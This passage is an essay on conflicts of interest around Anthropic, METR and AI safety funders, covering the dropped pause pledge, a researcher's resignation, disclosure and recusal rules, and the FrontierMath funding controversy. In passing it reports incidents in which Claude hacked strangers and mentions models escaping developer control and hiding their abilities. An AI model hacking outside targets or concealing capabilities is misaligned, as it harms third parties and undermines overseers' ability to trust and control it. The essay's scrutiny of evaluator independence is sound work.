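Grantees may have had reason to be careful about Anthropic, but by 2025 people with less to lose were criticising it openly. Some of the earliest complaints were about its candour. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism that year, she said she was no expert on it, did not identify with the terminology and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term".

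Users of the EA Forum found this hard to believe. Her husband co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions, and a 2017 wedding page described the couple as "excited about effective altruism". Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Critics worried that a company evasive about facts anyone could look up would also be evasive when more was at stake. Few of them objected to the ties themselves.

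An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading on their own. The employee identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did, but thought it was very hard for people to look good when a journalist searched for the most damning things they had ever said. Other users thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page. One of them, who recruits for EA organisations, said that a fair number of people had turned down leadership jobs for reasons such as not wanting their personal lives criticised on the forum. This is a rare first-hand report of criticism driving away potential staff, though it concerns criticism of people's private lives, not their money.

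Another commenter predicted that if people began to listen to effective altruists more, powerful rivals such as OpenAI would have a reason to repeatedly criticise the movement's financial ties to Anthropic. The commenter suggested a firewall between grantmakers and any funders with a stake in Anthropic.

Complaints about governance went further. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, summarises one critique, whose author thought Anthropic's board and trust were weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. The author also accused a co-founder of "a straightforward lie" about the company's old severance agreements. The co-founder had called their terms ambiguous, while former employees said the clauses forbidding criticism were explicit. Copies of the agreements would show whether the clauses were explicit. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's later stock market filing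 gives some support to the criticism of the trust.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had helped reassure people who wondered why a company that feared AI was building it. According to Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, the policy's core pledge was that if Anthropic's staff believed they could no longer control their tools, "they would stop building them". In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

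Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was giving up the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also had a low opinion of the earlier policy because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected everyday harms such as chatbots' errors.

Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, defended it publicly, and in October Dario Amodei was still saying it gave the company flexibility it needed. The case for flexibility resembles Scott Alexander's worry about shaming careful companies. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful rival could take the lead. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that can withdraw the promise then was never very constrained by it. People who had joined Anthropic or defended it because of the pledge had some reason to feel misled.

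Karnofsky's marriage matters because the decision depended partly on judgements that outsiders can hardly check, such as what OpenAI would do if Anthropic stopped.

### Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. According to a second Fortune (2026) report, he said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them well. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff believed "no one else will act responsibly" and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves, despite the risk.

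Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to the Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed the pause commitments seven months earlier.

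Dario Amodei's own answer was less careful. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res, described an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon and insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

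*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts about the resignation had 173 million views by 25 September, and that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested AI had gained more public attention in a week than in the whole previous year. Many lawmakers began calling for regulation. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for coordinated limits on the speed of AI development. He had already supported that idea in July, before Coxon resigned, when he was one of more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to find ways of slowing down.

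In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. People who leave no longer depend on the company for a salary and are usually freer to speak. But the company loses the people most likely to object from inside, and it can replace them with people who worry less. Coxon probably did more for public awareness by resigning than he could have with an internal memo, but it is much less clear that the hundredth researcher to leave would have the same effect.

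### A leaked bill and a list of mistakes

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

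Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it had openly advocated the same proposals since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had asked what the ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people reasonably take it as what the company is asking for.

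Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of the safety movement, then listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed hard to square with its warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the list and Dario Amodei's reply. Calvin's examples included:

- deals for $500 billion in computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research;
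- the February policy change;
- a second safety framework with no binding rules for models the company uses internally;
- a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration", a position Anthropic later walked back;
- the draft bill.

Amodei agreed that the letter, the bill and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place" could have been handled better. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business and defended both safety frameworks. He also said Anthropic had lost money or political goodwill by supporting California's SB 53 (and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed), putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He thought a company at the frontier could do more to raise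 the whole industry's standards.

He also welcomed the scrutiny. He wrote that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size almost every day, because "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

This exchange went better than most disputes on the EA Forum. Calvin named specific acts that others could check, and Amodei answered them and admitted some mistakes in how the company had communicated and lobbied. But he conceded nothing about the spending, the computing deals or the policy change, which have more to do with how fast Anthropic builds AI.

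### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers allege that Anthropic "races to build" self-improving AI before anyone else, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control and give too few people too much power. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

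According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center said in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Most of the facts hold up, but some of the wording goes too far. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is an odd word to use, since the company published the policy and Karnofsky defended it in public. Anthropic didn't hide the danger from investors either. Nolan reports that it warned them in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The lobbying charge fits the draft bill better than it fits SB 53. Whether this makes Anthropic unsafe depends on the standard. Mowshowitz had written three weeks earlier that a company could be the best available and still not be good enough.

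Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal winners. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Holly Elmore and Nate Soares, who want AI development to stop. Connor Leahy, whose company was criticised by Omega in 2023, and Emerson Spartz, a co-founder of Nonlinear, also signed.

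Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and several others run groups that raise money by campaigning against the frontier companies. As with Anthropic's staff, this is a reason to check their claims, most of which are easy to check.

The statement's organisers say they targeted only Anthropic because no rival presents itself as a safety company in the same way. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own words. But the statement also publicly condemns the company whose staff, in Coxon's view, best understood the danger, and does not condemn OpenAI. Alexander warned about this pattern in 2022. Investors still bought a record dollar amount of Anthropic's shares after the condemnation.

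Ten days later Nolan described an open break between Anthropic and some prominent people in AI safety, who had come to see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to that vision.

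### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

Amodei's September essay also drew attention to the people who check Anthropic's claims, because he called for stronger outside evaluation and METR was an obvious candidate. On 14 September Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), asked Congress to investigate. He argued in steps:

1. Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they now make up most of the foundation's portfolio.
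2. The shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.
3. Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of organisations around Anthropic, including those that fund METR.
4. METR therefore can't afford to publish anything that would stop the shares from rising.

He concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll".

The first step may be true, but nobody outside has confirmed it, since Moskovitz's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that holds the shares. The conclusion about the payroll is wrong as stated. METR takes donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is named, but the list ends with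 "many others" and gives no amounts, so readers can't use it to rule out a grant from either or to tell how much METR relies on any one donor.

METR also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Money from AI company staff could still reach METR through pooled funds, which collect donations from many people and let a manager choose the recipients. METR names two such sources, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR's published summary of its rule does not make clear whether it would have to refuse money that an Anthropic engineer gave to a pooled fund without directing the gift to METR. A fund could solve the problem by keeping such donations in a separate account and certifying that none went to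 METR.

METR's link to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, seems stronger than the one Bass chose. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has long relied mainly on Tallinn for its funding. Like Moskovitz, Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic and has long worried about what such companies might do, so it's hard to guess whether his money would make an evaluator easier or harder on the company.

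Even where such money exists, the share price is probably a weak influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of METR's budget came from donors whose wealth was entirely in Anthropic shares, and a harsh report lowered the price by 10%. If those donors cut their gifts in proportion, METR would lose 2% of its budget. An offended donor who stopped giving could do much more damage. But Geoff Ralston, a donor whom METR thanks by name, seems unlikely to take offence at criticism of Anthropic, because he signed the November statement.

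METR's reliance on access is easier to document. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations and for its wider research and engineering. A company that felt badly treated could withdraw this free use without affecting METR's donations. METR could reduce this risk by paying for the models it uses in general research, though it would then have to raise more money.

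METR's staff and ideas also come from the same circles. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. METR also prototyped the approach behind policies like Anthropic's, in which companies match their safeguards to what their models can do. It may therefore find it awkward to conclude that such policies don't work, and a rule about donations wouldn't change that.

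The claim that METR is a branch of Anthropic is therefore unsupported, but the milder claim that it isn't fully independent is right. Critics also disagree about which side METR is on. The "Moloch" essay, for example, predicted that METR would lose out to evaluators closer to Anthropic.

Stan (2026) put the general worry better than Bass did, arguing in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Depending on this money is a problem even if no evaluator is corrupt. If the companies' value collapsed, funding for checking them could collapse too, perhaps just as the companies were tempted to cut corners.

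### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

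Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It said evaluators could see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions, but should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on equity more clearly than the one on dependence, since it was using Anthropic's equipment and free tokens.

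The draft bill is also hard to reconcile with this. It would let AI companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator with many clients doesn't necessarily depend on any one of them, but if it wants to be hired again, it has a reason to please the company even when its fee is fixed.

The first major test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

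METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main estimate, based on a combined benchmark score, was a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

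Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this information could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research might help competitors do it. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which explanation is true without seeing what was removed.

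METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they know that some is missing and roughly what it was about. METR also said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The report contained at least one finding that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private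 data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was probably true but made the threshold seem further away than it was. Someone inside the company had to see the private report to discover this, and METR then told the public. That counts against the theory that METR can't publish anything Anthropic dislikes, though not strongly, because the finding probably didn't threaten anyone's finances. News that a company is improving its models twice as fast may alarm regulators but please shareholders.

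OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each can publish its own findings within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies therefore have a say in what evidence from their own assessments the public sees.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. A month later Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed the statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. If Hugging Face becomes an evaluator, Anthropic could reasonably ask how it will avoid bias against Anthropic.

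### The same facts in other hands

Opponents of AI regulation had been accusing Anthropic of self-interest for at least a year. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. Later that month Amodei (2025) answered such accusations in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressing that he wanted AI to benefit people and that he agreed with the vice-president about its promise.

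The attacks grew in September 2026 and began to include METR. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) reasonably points out that investors in AI companies also fund the institutions that assess them. But it also complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, though her views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly.

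Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, studied this backlash for the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts pushing the narrative, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included criticising METR, calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and tying AI safety to the "woke left". He found that each one spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

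Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that political work. Johnston thought the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applied as much to the accusers as to their targets. But he also found busy accounts with no known industry ties, including a few on the left, and agreed that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism.

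Johnston's analysis is good evidence that people with a stake in avoiding regulation spread these claims. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because Coxon's resignation was big enough news that many people could have posted at once without planning to. He also chose accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so his sample can't show how typical they were of everyone discussing it. Johnston also takes a side in the dispute, and he later signed the November statement. None of this settles whether the claims about METR's funding are true, which depends on METR's financial accounts.

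In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) answers the broader accusation that companies warn about extinction to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or higher. This evidence is a strong reply to the claim that companies invented the danger as marketing, but it doesn't show that any particular evaluator is independent.

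### What the criticism changed

Opponents used these conflicts of interest in September 2026, much as the EA Forum commenter had predicted. People who want less open criticism of such conflicts often fear that it will give opponents material, but these opponents didn't need critics within AI safety to supply it. Newspapers had already reported Moskovitz's investment, and METR listed its funders on its website. The attacks also followed warnings about AI from Coxon and Amodei, so silence about funding probably wouldn't have prevented the attacks. METR was better able to respond because it had already published its rules on donations.

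The November statement may have done more to help opponents of AI regulation. Its signers, many of whom want stronger regulation, accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which is close to what Sacks had said a year earlier. A politician who wants no AI law can now quote safety researchers against the proposals of the company that has lobbied hardest for one.

It's harder to say what the criticism achieved. METR's team began its work at Anthropic on 12 August, almost four weeks before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused that assessment. It may have encouraged Amodei to promise more outside evaluation in September, but Anthropic had also signed a White House accord that included a similar pledge. The clearest results are Amodei's admissions to Calvin, which required little sacrifice from the company. Its critics most want Anthropic to restore its commitment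 to pause and to stop racing to build self-improving AI, but it has done neither.

It is also unclear whether fear kept these critics quiet earlier. Until September, most public criticism from departing researchers was about OpenAI, according to Fortune. Anthropic's old non-disparagement clauses could explain some of that, and so could hopes of a job or a grant. But people may also have trusted the company until it changed its policy in February. Elmore and others had also been criticising it for years. Current employees openly supported Coxon in September, which would have been a surprising risk at a company that punished dissent.

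The prominent signatories on the November statement's website are mostly professors, authors and people who run their own organisations. None are from METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research. An evaluator has a good reason not to sign, since it would look biased the next time it assessed Anthropic, so the missing names are very weak evidence about whether anyone at these organisations was afraid to sign.

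## Disclosure and recusal rules in use

People who disagree about how harshly to criticise Anthropic or METR could still agree on rules for handling conflicts of interest before anyone complains. Organisations' five main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest, are internal disclosure, public disclosure, recusal, divestment and refusing the money. Divestment means getting rid of a stake, for example by selling shares, so it can resolve financial conflicts but not those that arise from relationships such as marriage. Refusing the money avoids taking on a financial stake in the first place.

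The stronger tools remove more of the conflict but usually have greater drawbacks. Telling a colleague about a conflict takes a minute, whereas recusal can deprive an organisation of the vote of its best-informed member.

### Open Philanthropy stops publishing its ties

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why the funder recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. The funder mainly wanted influence, which it would gain by having Karnofsky join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Two sentences near the end disclose that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

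Those two sentences affect how much a reader should trust the rest of the page. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best companies to get involved with, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy didn't say how much their views had counted, but a reader who knew where they worked could ask about it.

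That August, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties by default and removed most of its old disclosures from its website. Staff still had to tell the people who approved grants. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says some public disclosures had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It also says that good grantmakers often know the people in their field, so a ban on funding acquaintances would rule out some of the best grants. This is a good reason to allow such grants, but not a reason to keep the ties private.

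Open Philanthropy had already become less open in general. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that two blog posts on the risks of AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline of the reasoning. The general public had offered few helpful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied mostly on people who knew the subject well. He also worried that openness could help opponents of its grantees.

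A forum user called Larks argued in 2020 that these reasons had little to do with conflicts of interest, because disclosing an engagement takes one sentence even if explaining a view of AI may take 70 hours. Larks trusted Open Philanthropy's work "significantly less" after the change, because any decision might be biased and readers couldn't tell which ones were.

Larks accepted that Open Philanthropy had a better excuse than most for keeping details private. It advised a few rich donors, who could presumably see the details, whereas a fund that collects money from the public has to give donors some way to judge it. But people outside Open Philanthropy also had an interest in whether a $30 million grant to an AI company was wise, and they couldn't see the details.

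The privacy argument is stronger. A commenter in *Why not document the relationships between people in EA orgs?* wanted organisations to publish their policies, but expected most good candidates to turn down a job that required publishing their relationships. A funder could limit the harm by disclosing that an investigator has "a close personal tie" to a grantee without naming anyone, although people in a small field might guess who was involved.

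Open Philanthropy later published a summary of a more detailed policy. The policy required grant investigators to list any family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Open Philanthropy's lawyers decided which conflicts mattered and what to do about each one. They could have the investigator tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator from the grant. Staff would never face criticism for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose a conflict could count against them.

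This is a serious internal system, but outsiders can't see how often the lawyers used each remedy. The summary covers staff but not the main donors' interests, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic. There doesn't seem to be a newer public version under the name Coefficient Giving.

### One grant, three levels of rule

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants with money from EA donors, considered publishing more about its members' conflicts of interest. Habryka (2020), then a member of the fund, posted a draft policy in *Request for Feedback*. The draft divided conflicts into those that members would have to disclose to each other, those that the fund would have to publish if it made the grant, and those that would require a member to step aside.

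Suppose Marta asks for $40,000 to study whether AI models hide their abilities, and Felix sits on the fund. Under the draft, what Felix has to do depends on how he knows her:

- If they are friends who sometimes talk at conferences, he doesn't have to do anything.
- If they spent 60 hours together on a research project, he has to disclose it, at least to his colleagues, because the draft sets the threshold at 50 hours. He can still vote.
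- If they share a house, he can vote, but the fund has to publish the tie if he does and Marta gets the money.
- If they are dating, or broke up eight months ago, he has to step aside. The fund generally doesn't publish the reason.

The public could therefore learn the least about the closest ties. This is defensible, because Felix's relationship matters less to outsiders if he has no vote. Recusal also lets him keep private that he lives with Marta, which the fund would otherwise publish.

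The draft encouraged members to disclose grudges and rivalries as well as friendships. But the fund kept rejected applications private, so if a member with a grudge helped to reject Marta, outsiders would never find out. Habryka found this "a bit sad" and didn't know what else to do.

Some readers objected to how specific the draft was, including its mentions of shared drug experiences and "metamours" (the partners of one's partner). A user called HowieL warned that donors would remember these details and think worse of the fund than of institutions that had the same ties but described them vaguely. Habryka replied that he had seen conflicts of interest lead to abuses of power, that more than half of these cases involved romantic relationships, and that vague policies had done almost nothing about them. Most of the cases were confidential, so readers couldn't check his claim.

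Others thought the fund should never publish past relationships, because applicants might not apply or might feel pressured to reveal something they would regret. One suggested letting applicants ask for a particular member to step aside, so the fund would not need to publish anything.

### What happens if the expert steps aside

Will Bradshaw, another forum user, thought the draft was too lax. He wanted members to recuse themselves from cases involving close friends or current collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships.

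Habryka called recusal "a pretty bad tool". The members worked part-time and could spend only about an hour together on each grant. Usually only one or two of them knew enough to judge a project, and those members were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they recused themselves, the others would either pass up a good grant or take the expert's word for it and cast votes that only looked independent. He preferred to disclose the tie, seek more references and still count the expert's vote.

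Jonas Vollmer replied in May 2020 that the drawbacks of recusal seemed minimal, since the expert could still provide information and the others could still vote for the grant. The others would also have to investigate the grant more carefully, which Habryka seemed to want. Vollmer thought public disclosure caused more trouble because it intruded on people's privacy.

In Habryka's experience, though, people who recuse themselves stop arguing for a grant, which makes it much less likely to be approved. Recusal would therefore put applicants at a disadvantage for having worked with a grantmaker, and give grantmakers a reason to avoid the projects they found most exciting.

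Larks thought the kind of recusal under discussion was too weak. A Supreme Court judge who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote. If an expert with a conflict still effectively decides the grant, the policy achieves nothing, so Larks wanted the other members to research the application themselves.

The disagreement is partly about time, which a fund can pay for. Suppose an outside expert charges $150 an hour and needs five hours to review Marta's application. The review would cost $750, which is about 2% of her $40,000 grant but would be 15% of a $5,000 grant. So recusal with an outside reviewer makes sense for large grants, while disclosure may be enough for small ones. The fund would still have to find an expert who isn't a friend of Marta's.

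Another commenter, Hamish Hobbs, recommended a system like the Australian public service's. Staff there report any conflict, real or apparent, to a senior manager, who chooses a remedy and keeps a private record in case someone raises concerns later. Open Philanthropy's later policy is similar, but lawyers take the manager's role. This approach protects privacy but depends on the manager being independent, which FTX's head of compliance was not.

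### Evaluators and trainers

Independent evaluators differ most clearly on whether to take companies' money. METR refuses it but accepts free use of the companies' models. Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn fees, as their counterparts in established industries do. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on its findings, and it refuses separate grants or investments from any company it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

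The ban on separate grants stops a company from paying a normal fee and then rewarding a favourable report with a donation. But Apollo, unlike METR, still has a reason to want the next contract.

Apollo also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Under the rule as published, someone who owns Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI, and a damaging report on OpenAI might raise the value of those shares. Apollo's published norms don't cover marriages, friendships or past jobs, but they describe only part of its internal policy.

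METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the report they affect. Disclosing them there is useful because readers learn about the conflict while they are deciding whether to believe the findings. METR's short public summary contains no specific rules about staff shares or relationships; its full policy is a separate document.

MATS, which trains safety researchers, doesn't assess companies, but its graduates may assess or work for them. MATS's *Financial Transparency* links to its conflict-of-interest policy and lists the donations MATS has received, with dates and amounts. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied about $20.0 million (96%) of the $20.9 million in cash donations listed for 2025.

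Gifts to MATS from AI companies were tiny by comparison. Anthropic gave credits worth about $35,000 in 2024, Google gave $100,000 worth in 2025, and OpenAI gave access to its products worth $120,000 in 2026. Thinking Machines gave research grants of unstated value. MATS's main funder and the places its trainees hope to work are probably greater concerns for its independence than these gifts. Outsiders can work this out because MATS publishes the amounts.

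### Does publishing a policy change anything?

In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, Kaufman (2023) asked EA organisations to publish their policies. The Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations already did so, but many EA groups did not, including some grantmakers. The EA Funds website repeatedly mentioned a policy without linking to it.

Kaufman gave three benefits of publishing conflict-of-interest policies: people who wanted to change the community's norms could see the existing ones, organisations could borrow from each other, and anyone worried about a particular case could check which rules should have applied. Publishing an existing policy takes little effort and reveals nothing about anyone's private life.

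Kaufman's request worked fairly well. Rethink Priorities shared its policies the same day, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, followed about a month later. GiveWell had published its rules on workplace relationships by early April, and an Open Philanthropy employee linked to the organisation's summary in April 2024. Kaufman accused nobody of wrongdoing and asked for something organisations could easily do.

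Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities expected "the real value" to come from noticing conflicts and enforcing the rules. He doubted that having a written policy, which staff might not understand, mattered much.

Publication at least helped an outsider find possible gaps. Kaufman noticed that Rethink Priorities' board policy seemed to cover only financial conflicts, and that its staff policy didn't make clear when employees who started dating each other had to disclose it. Wildeford explained that a separate policy covered personal relationships, and Kaufman asked him to publish that too. But nobody in the discussion had evidence that organisations with public policies make less biased decisions. Wildeford is probably right that a policy does little by itself, though outsiders can't easily complain about a broken rule if they have never seen the rule.

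### FrontierMath and the cost of telling people late

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled o3, a model that scored just over 25%. The same day, Epoch first acknowledged in its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

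A contractor who posts as Meemi complained about this the following month in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems, to prevent leaks. According to AI News, Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have special access and would have reconsidered taking part if they had.

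Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised, and the organisation set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

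The contract only partly explains the lack of disclosure. Besiroglu wrote that it had limited what Epoch could say, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch AI had told some of its contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and it later acknowledged that nothing had prevented it from telling all of them.

Disclosure in December came too late for the contributors, because a mathematician who thinks it is dangerous to help OpenAI build better models needs to know who is paying before writing a problem. Readers of the o3 announcement needed to know about OpenAI's access when they saw the score, but Epoch didn't explain the access until January.

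OpenAI's access to the problems made o3's score harder to trust. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Commenters pointed out that even without training on the problems, it could use them to choose the best-scoring version of a model. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed the result but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who thought OpenAI should reveal whether it had trained on the material, even indirectly.

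One commenter objected only to Epoch hiding that it had taken OpenAI's money and shared the solutions. Earlier disclosure would have satisfied that commenter, but not critics who thought the work itself was harmful because it gave OpenAI a better way to measure and improve its models.

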